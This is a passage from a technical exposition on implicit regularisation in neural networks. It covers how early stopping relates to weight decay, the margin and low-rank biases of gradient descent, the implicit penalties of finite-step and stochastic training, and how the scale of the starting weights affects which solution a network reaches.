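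$$\alpha_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{(1 - \eta\lambda_i)^{-t} - 1}.$$

In the example, 10 steps give penalties of 0, 0.54 and 0.99. Early stopping is therefore a form of weight decay that penalises steep directions less.

This also gives an exact Bayesian reading, since a quadratic penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, here with variance $1/\alpha_i$ along direction $i$. The prior is a strange one. It depends on the stopping time and on the training inputs, which determine the eigenvalues, though not on the targets. (Another Bayesian reading treats the stopped run as variational inference, which approximates a posterior with a simpler distribution.)

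### What the mismatch costs

Ali and colleagues also worked out how much worse the stopped solution can be. They considered linear regression and measured the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones, $w^0$. Write $\tau = \eta t$ for the elapsed training time and let the steps become very small, so that $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$ becomes $e^{-\tau\lambda_i}$. With noise of variance 1, direction $i$ contributes

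$$(w_i^0)^2\, e^{-2\tau\lambda_i} + \frac{(1 - e^{-\tau\lambda_i})^2}{\lambda_i} \quad\text{for early stopping,}$$

$$\frac{(w_i^0)^2}{(1 + \tau\lambda_i)^2} + \frac{\tau^2\lambda_i}{(1 + \tau\lambda_i)^2} \quad\text{for weight decay with } \alpha = 1/\tau.$$

In each line, the first term is the part of the true weight the method has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has fitted. Because $e^{-x} \le 1/(1+x)$, the first term is never larger for early stopping than for weight decay. Because $1 - e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,x/(1+x)$, the second is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times as large. The total for early stopping is therefore at most 1.69 times the total for weight decay, for any stopping time, inputs and true weights.

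If the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction and both methods use their best settings, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, it was 1.0036.

In the three-weight example, suppose each true weight has an average square of 1. The expected squared distance is then 1.64 after 10 steps and 1.58 for weight decay with α = 1, but 101.1 if training runs to convergence without weight decay. Almost all of the 101.1 comes from the flattest direction, where the data constrain the weights so weakly that fitting them exactly multiplies the noise variance by 100. Stopping at a reasonable time matters much more than choosing early stopping over weight decay.

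Weight decay has a slight advantage in this example because one α suits all three directions, while one stopping time does not. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky derived the best stopping time for a single direction, which Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, quote as

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\ln(1 + \lambda_i \cdot \mathrm{SNR}),$$

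where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio, equal to 1 here. The best times are about 0.24, 0.69 and 1.00, so a run that stops at τ = 1 has trained too long along the two steeper directions.

Early stopping can also have the advantage. If $\tau\lambda_i = 10$, gradient descent leaves 0.005 per cent of the true weight unlearned, while weight decay leaves 9 per cent. This difference matters when the true weights lie mostly along steep directions. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, under fairly mild assumptions about the inputs, the excess error of stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant factor larger than that of weight decay. On some problems, weight decay does worse than early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples, even with the best possible α. So early stopping is more than a quick approximation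 to weight decay, at least in linear models.

Early stopping also closely matches weight decay when a linear model learns a sequence of tasks without returning to old data. Karpel and Soudry (2026) found in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* that, when there are many tasks, training for a fixed number of steps per task with a well-chosen step size does nearly as well as optimally tuned weight decay.

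### From quadratic errors to networks

Part of the argument survives without the quadratic formula. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, needed only a smooth, convex error, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. With small enough steps, each step then reduces the squared distance to any reference point $z$ by at least $2\eta\,(E(w_t) - E(z))$, where $w_t$ is the final weight setting. (If $z$ has the higher error, this amount is negative and the distance may grow.) Adding up all $t$ steps from a start at zero gives

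$$E(w_t) - E(z) \le \frac{1}{2\eta t}\big(\|z\|^2 - \|w_t - z\|^2\big) \le \frac{1}{2\eta t}\|z\|^2.$$

The last expression is the weight-decay penalty on $z$ with α = 1/(ηt). Another weight setting can therefore fit the data better than the stopped one, but by no more than the penalty that weight decay would have charged for it. Paik and colleagues turn this into a two-sided bound:

$$\min_w\Big[E(w) + \tfrac{1}{4\eta t}\|w\|^2\Big] \;\le\; E(w_t) + \tfrac{1}{4\eta t}\|w_t\|^2 \;\le\; \min_w\Big[E(w) + \tfrac{1}{\eta t}\|w\|^2\Big].$$

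The left side is the lowest penalised error for α = 1/(2ηt), and the right side is the lowest for α = 2/(ηt). In terms of penalised error, the match is therefore accurate to within a factor of two in each direction. The weights can differ more. For smooth convex problems in general, Wu and colleagues report that the weights from the two methods differ in size by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

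The training error of an MLP is not convex. Swapping two hidden units gives a second weight setting with the same error. Halfway between the two settings, both units have identical weights, so the network in effect has one fewer unit and usually fits worse. A convex error could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The curvature also changes as the weights move, and a direction that is flat at the start may become steep later, so there is no fixed set of eigenvalues to put into the formula.

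An MLP cannot be trained from zero, because if all its weights and biases are zero, every ReLU or tanh unit outputs zero and the gradient is zero for every parameter except the output biases. Training has to start from random weights, and stopping early keeps the network near those weights rather than near zero. If the initial weights are large, staying close to them does not keep the function smooth.

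Bishop derived the equivalence but still recommended an explicit penalty. He called early stopping "largely ad-hoc" because the result depends on the path the weights take, and hence on the starting weights and the optimiser's settings. A single stopping time also cannot reproduce separate decay constants for different groups of weights. MacKay's method infers these constants without held-out data. Hoang and colleagues have since derived a stopping time from the training data alone, but only for linear models, including a linear layer trained on top of a network whose other weights stay fixed.

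The equivalence is therefore a good reason to expect short training to restrain an MLP in a somewhat similar way to weight decay. However, we cannot infer from it which α corresponds to a given number of steps, or whether the restraint will improve the test error.

### When stopping helps

The usual argument for early stopping is that a network first learns patterns that many examples share, and only later memorises labels that no pattern explains. The quadratic model behaves this way if the shared patterns lie along steep directions. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) reports similar behaviour in an MLP with one hidden layer, where, unlike in the quadratic model, the curvature changes during training.

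They studied networks with $m$ hidden units and targets that depend on a single hidden direction in the input, plus noise. Their method comes from statistical physics. It replaces the individual weights by a few averaged quantities, which is accurate when the inputs have many dimensions, and it also approximates the hidden units' nonlinearity. Their predictions agreed well with SGD runs on real two-layer networks. For networks with small starting weights in the output layer, they distinguish three periods:

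- In a time that does not depend on $m$, the network finds the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together, with almost no gap between them.
- From then until a time of order $m$, training error falls slowly and test error stays roughly constant.
- At times of order $m$ and beyond, the network fits the noise. Training error goes to zero, test error rises, and the network loses the direction it had found, which they call "feature unlearning".

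The delay comes from the output weights. The sum of their absolute values must reach the order of $\sqrt{m}$ before the network can fit noise, and gradient descent takes a time proportional to $m$ to increase them that much. If the number of training examples per weight stays the same, a network ten times as wide therefore takes about ten times as long to overfit. Early stopping works here by limiting the size of the weights, as in Bishop's derivation, and a wide network leaves a long period in which to stop training.

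However, Neyshabur and colleagues saw no significant overfitting in MLPs of the same shape, even when they randomised some labels. The theory may predict more harm because it assumes that inputs have no structure of their own, whereas images do.

Early stopping can matter even more for classifiers than for regression models. In overparameterised logistic regression, a linear model that outputs class probabilities, the training data are usually separable. Once the weights separate the classes, making them larger always increases the probability of the training labels. Without stopping, the weights therefore grow for ever, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 even where the true class is uncertain. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that the excess error in those probabilities vanishes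 with early stopping but becomes infinite if training continues indefinitely. To classify accurately, gradient descent with early stopping needs only polynomially many examples, whereas any solution that fits the training set perfectly can need exponentially many.

Test error can have more than one minimum during training, which makes it harder to decide when to stop. In epoch-wise double descent, it falls, rises and then falls again as training continues (an epoch is one pass through the training set). According to *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), Nakkiran and colleagues found that the effect is stronger when more labels are wrong. In the experiments in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the effect disappeared when the label noise was removed. Label noise has a similar effect when the size of the network varies instead of the training time. *The Effect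 of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) describes a peak in test error near the smallest network size that can fit the training set, and this peak grows with the share of wrong labels.

*Forget Me Not* (2025) attributes the rise in test error to the network memorising wrong labels. Most of the examples it memorises later have correct labels, and it learns general but difficult patterns from them, so test error falls again. Linear models can produce the same curve when they learn different directions at different speeds. Each direction has its own best stopping time, and several U-shaped curves with minima at different times can add up to a curve with two dips. Anyone who stops training when test error first rises would then miss the second improvement.

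### When the model already contains the penalty

Early stopping does not always help when labels are noisy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found the exact condition under which it helps a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between a new input and each training input. Kernel methods learn no features, but they also describe very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. In their data, a fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule.

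When the inputs have many dimensions, the similarity measure splits into two parts. The linear part learns the rule. The nonlinear part is close to zero for any two different inputs, because random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. It can therefore fit each training label individually with almost no effect on predictions elsewhere. Let $b$ be the strength of the nonlinear part relative to the linear one. After training has fitted every label exactly, the rule's component along a direction with eigenvalue $s$ has the factor

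$$\frac{s}{s + b},$$

which is the weight-decay fraction with $b$ in place of α. The capacity to memorise thus acts as a penalty on the rule.

The best value of $b$ depends only on the fraction of random labels:

$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1 - \varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

The value of $b_c$ is 0.94 with 10 per cent random labels and 1.45 with 20 per cent. If $b$ is smaller than $b_c$, the built-in penalty is too weak, and stopping early improves the test error. If $b$ is larger, the penalty is already too strong, and test error keeps falling until the model fits the training data exactly, so stopping early doesn't help. At $b = b_c$, the exact fit has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family achieves at any stopping time. The gains from stopping early can be small. With one kernel, it helped only when more than 26 per cent of the labels were random, and then by a few tenths of a percentage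 point.

### Networks that generalise after training to zero error

The main objection to early stopping as an explanation is that many networks generalise well without it. The substitute for weight decay, $1/(\eta t)$, goes to zero as $t$ increases, yet the MLPs of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues generalised after fitting their training sets completely.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová made the test harder by adding noise. They trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles from CIFAR-10, giving each automobile a random "cat" or "dog" label, and measured test error on new cats and dogs. They trained for 1,500 epochs without weight decay. In small or shallow networks, test error rose as the networks memorised the automobiles. In large, deep networks, test error was lowest after the networks had memorised every automobile, and it barely rose afterwards.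 The result held with other optimisers, batch sizes and loss functions. When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead, test error rose visibly in some architectures, though less than in the shallow networks. The experiment shows that a network can fit a large amount of noise and still have little to gain from early stopping, but all the networks were convolutional, so it does not establish whether the same is true of deep MLPs.

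This limits the explanation but doesn't refute it. Early stopping can explain good generalisation in networks whose training stops before they fit all the data, including many of those trained in the 1990s. It may also play some part after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent, because a network can classify every example correctly while its training error is still above the minimum. That was true of the networks trained on cats, dogs and automobiles, whose squared error was still positive after 1,500 epochs. In the quadratic example, 100 steps reach the minimum in the two steeper directions but cover less than a tenth of the distance to it in the flattest one. But the large networks' test error barely changed during the later epochs, so stopping before the minimum probably isn't why they generalised.

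One part of the derivation does apply even if training never stops. If $\lambda_i = 0$, the fraction $1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t$ is zero for every $t$, so gradient descent never moves the weights from their starting values along a completely flat direction. An overparameterised network has many such directions.

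## How gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit perfectly

Gradient descent does not change a linear model's weights along directions in which the loss is flat, so from a given starting point it can reach only one of the many weight settings that fit the data exactly. This is the simplest case in which the optimiser determines which solution training finds, without a penalty term.

### The solution nearest the start

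Take linear regression, $f(x; w) = w \cdot x$, with fewer examples than weights. The gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla E(w) = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i,$$

so each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights. Suppose that gradient descent starts at $w_0$ and converges to an interpolating solution $\hat w$, as it does whenever one exists and the steps are small enough. Then $\hat w - w_0$ is also a weighted sum of training inputs. Let $v$ be any other interpolating solution. Since $v$ and $\hat w$ give the same output on every training input, $(v - \hat w)\cdot x_i = 0$ for all $i$. The vector $v - \hat w$ is therefore perpendicular to $\hat w - w_0$, and by Pythagoras

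$$\|v - w_0\|^2 = \|v - \hat w\|^2 + \|\hat w - w_0\|^2.$$

Every other solution is farther from the start than $\hat w$, so gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution nearest its starting weights.

With a single data point, $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = 5$, the solutions form the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, and every gradient descent step is a multiple of $(1, 2)$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, gradient descent reaches $(1, 2)$. Starting from $(3, 0)$, the output is already 3, and adding 0.4 times $(1, 2)$ supplies the missing 2, so it reaches $(3.4, 0.8)$. Both solutions fit perfectly, but on the input $(2, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the training input, the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 6, just as their starting weights did.

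Random batches make no difference here, because the gradient of a batch is also a weighted sum of training inputs. Momentum makes no difference either, because it adds part of the previous step, which is itself such a sum.

Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. Weight decay gives the same solution in the limit as α goes to zero, which helps explain why training without a penalty can work. A model with a tiny α has a very low marginal likelihood, but its most probable weights are still these smallest ones.

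The solution nearest zero depends on the units of the inputs. If we multiply the second input by 10, this solution becomes about $(0.012, 0.249)$, and the second input then supplies 4.99 of the output instead of 4. The theorem identifies the solution that gradient descent reaches, but how well that solution predicts depends on whether small weights in the chosen units suit the problem.

### Classifiers and the widest margin

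When gradient descent trains logistic regression on separable data, the weights grow without limit, so there is no nearest solution to reach. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the training error is $\sum_i \log(1 + e^{-y_i w\cdot x_i})$. The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out that direction. For any separable data, any starting weights and small enough steps, they proved that the weights after $t$ steps are

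$$w_t = \hat w \log t + \rho_t, \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\rho_t$ grows so slowly that it eventually becomes negligible. The vector $\hat w$ defines the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the closest training example. (That distance is $1/\|w\|$ when the closest example has $y_i\, w\cdot x_i = 1$, so the smallest weights give the widest margin.) An older method, the hard-margin support vector machine, searches for this boundary directly.

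An example with a large score $q_i = y_i\, w\cdot x_i$ contributes roughly $e^{-q_i} x_i y_i$ to each gradient descent step. When one example has a score of 10 and another a score of 20, the first has about 22,000 times as much influence. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect the direction of the weights, which becomes a positive combination of those examples. Only the widest-margin boundary satisfies this condition.

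*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the role of the widest margin in classification to that of the smallest weights in regression. The parallel with weight decay also holds, since logistic regression with a vanishing quadratic penalty gives the same boundary, according to *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025). Unlike in regression, the starting weights don't affect the final direction, because the term $\hat w \log t$ keeps growing while they stay fixed.

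Gradient descent approaches that direction very slowly. The training error falls in proportion to $1/t$, but for almost all data sets the distance from the final direction falls only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the training error by a factor of about 1,000 but the distance by only about half. Training can therefore still improve a classifier when its training error is already tiny.

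Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without a penalty.

| Epoch | Training images misclassified | Held-out images misclassified | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The log loss is minus the average log probability of the correct label. It rises because larger weights make the network more confident, including on the images it gets wrong. Stopping training when the log loss began to rise would have produced a worse classifier. Almost all the improvement came before epoch 2,000, and the next 2,000 epochs gained only 0.02 percentage points.

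A wide margin helps to explain generalisation because, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out, there are standard guarantees that large-margin classifiers generalise well. The randomisation test of Zhang and colleagues showed that any explanation must take the labels into account. The margin does depend on them, since random labels will usually force the boundary closer to some examples. But the widest margin isn't always the best choice. Wu and colleagues' result on early stopping shows that any perfect fit, including the one with the widest margin, can need exponentially many examples.

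The choice of optimiser also affects which solution training reaches. Adam is a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In a small demonstration by Soudry and colleagues, it separated the classes but had not reached the widest margin after two million epochs.

### Margins in networks with several layers

A ReLU network without biases has a useful property: multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network makes its output eight times as large. Networks with this property are called homogeneous, and their margin has to be measured relative to the size of the weights:

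$$\mu(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i f(x_i; w)}{\|w\|^L}.$$

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin result to such networks. With the exponential error $E = \sum_i e^{-y_i f(x_i; w)}$, they defined a smoothed margin

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\log(1/E)}{\|w\|^L},$$

which approaches $\mu$ as the weights grow. Once $E$ is below 1, every training example is correctly classified. From then on, they proved,

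$$\frac{d \log\tilde\mu}{dt} \;\ge\; L\, \Big\|\frac{d}{dt}\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big\|^2 \Big/ \frac{d\log\|w\|}{dt}.$$

Because the weights keep growing, the right side is never negative, and it is positive whenever their direction changes. So the smoothed margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction changes. The result also holds for the usual logistic and multi-class errors.

This is probably the strongest theorem supporting the optimiser's role in MLPs where all layers train, but its conclusion is weaker than in the linear case. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the widest margin. Every optimum satisfies these conditions, but in a network other points can too, and Lyu and Li note that gradient descent can miss the widest margin. For ReLU networks, their proof also requires infinitesimal steps. With steps of ordinary size, it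 covers only smoother units, such as those that square their input.

In their experiments, the margin kept growing in convolutional networks on MNIST, including networks with biases, which the theorem does not cover. Growth was slow with a fixed step size. When they increased the step size as the error fell, the training error dropped below $10^{-800}$ and the margin grew much faster. Longer training also made the networks noticeably more robust, meaning an image had to change more before its predicted class changed.

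The theorem is also limited to the size of the weights. Soudry and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew how to translate this into a general statement about which functions a nonlinear network tends to learn.

### Low rank, and why no norm describes it

The translation is easier for linear networks, which are MLPs without the nonlinear function. Multiplying two weight matrices gives a single matrix, $W = W_2 W_1$, so two layers can represent the same functions as one if the hidden layer is wide enough. But the second layer changes how the network learns.

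Each component of $W$ is a product $ab$ of one weight from each layer. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$, so a small product grows exponentially, at a rate set by the component's strength in the data. If two components start at one millionth and one is twice as strong as the other, the weaker one grows only a thousandfold, to one thousandth, in the time the stronger one grows a millionfold.

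*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) proved that, in the limit where the starting weights approach zero, a two-layer linear network learns its components one after another, strongest first. A one-layer linear model learns them all at the same time. During training, the two-layer network passes close to the best rank-one solution, then the best rank-two solution, and so on. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns that its rows combine, so in a rank-one matrix every row is a multiple of the same row. The proof assumes specially aligned starting weights and restricts the correlations in the data.

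A low-rank preference is useful for matrix completion, the task of predicting a matrix's missing entries from the others. Gunasekar and colleagues observed that gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find low-rank matrices. They conjectured that it minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths of a matrix's components. Because a norm measures size, this conjecture would have been a natural successor to the nearest-solution theorem. Arora and colleagues conjectured instead that no norm could describe the behaviour.

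Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the dispute in Arora's favour with a table of four entries, one of them missing:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network's current matrix has entries $a, b$ in the first row and $c, d$ in the second. Its determinant, $ad - bc$, equals $-1$ for every exact solution. But Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant never changes sign in the limit of tiny steps if the starting weights are balanced between the layers. If it starts positive, $ad$ must stay above $bc$, so as $b$ and $c$ approach 1 and $d$ approaches 0, $a$ must exceed roughly $1/d$. When $d$ is 0.01, $a$ is at least about 100, and $a$ goes to infinity as the error goes to zero.

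Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, even though solutions with small norms exist, such as $a = 0$, which minimises the nuclear norm. Meanwhile, the matrix approaches rank one. For example, when $a = 100$ and $d = 0.01$, the rows are $(100, 1)$ and $(1, 0.01)$, so the first is 100 times the second. About half of all random starts have a positive determinant, and making the starting weights smaller doesn't change the determinant's sign.

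The example also works when nothing becomes infinite. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) repeats the argument with a small nonzero number in place of the zero. If that number is 0.1, an exact fit from a positive start requires $a \ge 10$, and $a = 10$ gives rank one.

Razin and Cohen suggest that rank may describe implicit regularisation better than any norm. They found a similar tendency in experiments with tensors (tables with more than two dimensions), which correspond to a certain kind of nonlinear network, though not to an MLP. A preference for low rank improves generalisation only if the true pattern has low rank. In their four-entry table, the prediction grows without limit, which is rarely sensible.

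### What finite steps add

Most of these proofs treat training as gradient flow, which is continuous motion down the gradient. Real training takes steps of finite size $\eta$, and *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) showed that the finite step size itself has a regularising effect.

Let $g$ be the gradient of $E$ and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. Because the gradient changes along the way, gradient flow over a time $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g + \frac{\eta^2}{2} Hg$, plus smaller terms. Gradient descent moves them by exactly $-\eta g$. To find a flow that matches gradient descent, we can replace $g$ with $g + \frac{\eta}{2}Hg$, which cancels the extra term. Since $Hg$ is half the gradient of $\|g\|^2$, this new flow descends a modified error:

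$$\tilde E(w) = E(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla E(w)\|^2.$$

Gradient descent behaves roughly like gradient flow with a penalty on regions where the loss is steep, and larger steps make the penalty stronger. The penalty vanishes at any solution with zero error, so the same solutions still fit perfectly. But the penalty changes the path that training takes, and in a network a different path can lead to a different solution.

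Barrett and Dherin illustrated this with a model that has two weights and one data point, $f(x) = abx$. With $x = 1$ and a target of 1, the solutions form the curve $ab = 1$. Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, while each finite step multiplies it by $1 - \eta^2 r^2$, where $r$ is the remaining error $1 - ab$. From $(3, 0)$, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ leads to $(3, 0.3)$ and reduces $a^2 - b^2$ from 9 to 8.91. On the curve of solutions, a smaller difference between $a^2$ and $b^2$ means smaller weights overall, so finite steps lead to smaller weights in this model, although only slightly at this step size. In linear regression, the endpoint is the solution nearest the starting point whatever the step size.

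They also trained MLPs on MNIST with widths from 50 to 1,600 and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted the training data exactly, those trained with larger steps had smaller gradients, lay in flatter regions of the loss surface and had higher test accuracy. Step size affects training in several ways, so this correlation doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Adding the penalty explicitly is a better test, and it raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, by more than 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The derivation holds only for moderate step sizes, and the limit is hard to calculate for a given network.

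SGD has a corresponding formula, derived by Smith and colleagues. Let $E$ now be the average error over the training set, and let $E_1, \dots, E_K$ be the average errors on $K$ batches of equal size. The modified error is

$$E(w) + \frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{k=1}^K \|\nabla E_k(w)\|^2 = E(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla E(w)\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{k=1}^K \|\nabla E_k(w) - \nabla E(w)\|^2.$$

The last term penalises differences between the batches' gradients. If two batches have slopes of 3 and $-3$, the full gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero for full-batch gradient descent but $9\eta/4$ for SGD. SGD therefore tends towards weights that suit each batch separately.

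### Replacing the noise with a penalty

If this penalty explains why small batches help, adding it to full-batch training should give the same accuracy without any randomness. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021).

| Training method | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
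| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With a limit on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With the squared-gradient penalty as well | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalised runs also used twice the step size, but doubling the step size without the penalty gave only 93.75 per cent. Adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already applies the penalty implicitly.

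These runs were still partly random because the images were cropped and flipped at random during training. Geiping and colleagues removed this randomness by preparing ten altered copies of each image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11 per cent and SGD 95.20 per cent. Without any altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent and carefully tuned SGD 90.07 per cent.

Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation, at least in these networks. Most of the original 20-point gap came from poor optimisation, because the full-batch run had made only 300 updates and its training was unstable. The penalty accounted for just under two points. Neyshabur and colleagues' MLPs generalised about equally well with full-batch conjugate gradient descent, which is further evidence that the noise is not necessary.

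Geiping and colleagues matched SGD only after adding a penalty that reproduced the effect of its noise, so the experiment is not evidence against implicit regularisation in general. It also does not show what happens without explicit regularisation, because all the main runs used weight decay.

### Measuring the effect in trained networks

Theories of implicit regularisation usually predict a particular penalty. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, developed a way to estimate such penalties from a network's training. If the trained weights minimise $E(w) + R(w)$ for some unknown penalty $R$, the two gradients must cancel, so $\nabla R = -\nabla E$. One proposes a form for $R$ and finds the strength that makes the gradients match best. For weight decay, the best estimate is

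$$\hat\alpha = -\frac{w \cdot \nabla E(w)}{\|w\|^2}.$$

For example, a single weight of 2 and a slope of $-1$ give an estimate of 0.5. A real network gives one equation per weight, and how well they match indicates whether the proposed form is adequate. A second check is to retrain the network with the estimated penalty in place of the feature under study.

Rudoler and colleagues tested the method on several problems with known answers. It recovered penalties they had added to ReLU networks, except when these were very weak or very strong. In linear regression, it recovered the quadratic penalty that Ali and colleagues had derived for early stopping. To measure the effect of finite steps, Rudoler's team compared actual gradient steps with an accurate calculation of gradient flow in MLPs with five hidden layers of tanh units, trained on MNIST. They recovered Barrett and Dherin's coefficient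 of $\eta/4$. This confirms that the modified error describes individual steps in real MLPs but, as they point out, doesn't prove that the effect explains test accuracy.

They then applied the method to dropout, for which no exact penalty is known in deep networks. In 480 MLPs trained on MNIST, weight decay explained only a small part of the gradient. For one architecture, they retrained ten networks with the estimated weight decay instead of dropout. Median test accuracy was 97.85 per cent with the estimated weight decay, 98.35 with dropout and 97.86 with neither. The estimated penalty had essentially no benefit, so dropout in these networks isn't equivalent to a single weight-decay term.

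When a network fits its data exactly, the endpoint version of the method can't detect how gradient descent chose that solution. The gradient of $E$ is zero at zero error, so the estimated penalty is zero too. This happens even in linear regression from a zero start, where gradient descent selects the solution with the smallest norm from infinitely many that fit. Detecting this selection requires following the whole training path or comparing the solution with others that fit equally well.

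### Which results apply to MLPs

| Tendency | Where there is a proof | Evidence for ordinary MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest solution | Linear regression | Holds approximately for very wide networks whose weights barely move |
| Widest margin | Logistic regression; in a weaker form, ReLU networks without biases and with infinitesimal steps | No proof for finite steps with ReLU units |
| Low rank | Some linear networks | No proof |
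| Small gradients | Any sufficiently smooth error, for moderate steps | Covers tanh networks; experiments agree for ReLU networks |

An exact margin result also holds for a ReLU MLP in which only one layer is trained. If each hidden unit eventually stops switching between on and off for each training example, the output is then linear in that layer's weights, and Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies directly. The argument fails when all the layers are trained, because each layer's inputs then keep changing.

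These results are good evidence that gradient descent systematically tends towards certain solutions, and that these are often simple in some sense. They don't establish that this tendency is why MLPs generalise, because none of the theorems compares the solution gradient descent finds with a typical interpolating solution of the same network, which might generalise just as well.

The nearest-solution result also shows that the trained network can depend heavily on its starting weights. In very wide networks, the weights may move so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of them, and training then ends near the solution closest to the starting weights. Any part of the starting function that the data do not determine remains in the trained network, so small starting weights are harmless, but large ones may not be.

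## How the size of the starting weights changes the result

Two networks that differ only in the scale of their starting weights, $s$, have the same training error to minimise and the same set of perfect fits, but they can end up with quite different test errors. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) trained an MLP with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST without a regularisation term, multiplying the standard starting weights by different values of $s$. Every network classified all the training images correctly, but test error was about 1.4 per cent for scales up to 2 and about 2.4 per cent for scales of 50 or more.

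The scale matters because it determines how much the weights have to change, relative to their size, before the network fits the data.

### The linear regime and the neural tangent kernel

Close to its starting weights $w_0$, a network is approximately a linear function of its weights:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

Here each entry of $\nabla f(x; w_0)$ measures how strongly one weight affects the output on input $x$. If the approximation holds throughout training, the network is a linear model with these gradients as its inputs. It can still represent nonlinear functions of $x$, but gradient descent on squared error ends at the perfect fit nearest the starting weights, as in linear regression.

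In this regime, a training step that raises the output on $x$ also changes the output on another input $x'$, in proportion to

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x'; w_0).$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are by comparing the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the linear regime, also called lazy or kernel training, the architecture and starting weights fix this kernel before training. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the gradients change during training, and the hidden units come to respond to different features of the input.

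Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derived a simple test for which regime to expect. To correct an output error of size $|y - f|$, the weights must move a distance of about $|y - f|/\|\nabla f\|$. Multiplying this distance by the rate at which the gradient changes, relative to its size, gives

$$\kappa = |y - f|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

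If κ is much smaller than 1, the network fits the data before its gradients have changed noticeably. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by $s$ multiplies the first derivatives by $s^{L-1}$ and the second derivatives by $s^{L-2}$. So κ falls as $1/s^L$, as long as the starting output stays small. In a two-layer network, making the weights ten times as large makes κ a hundred times smaller.

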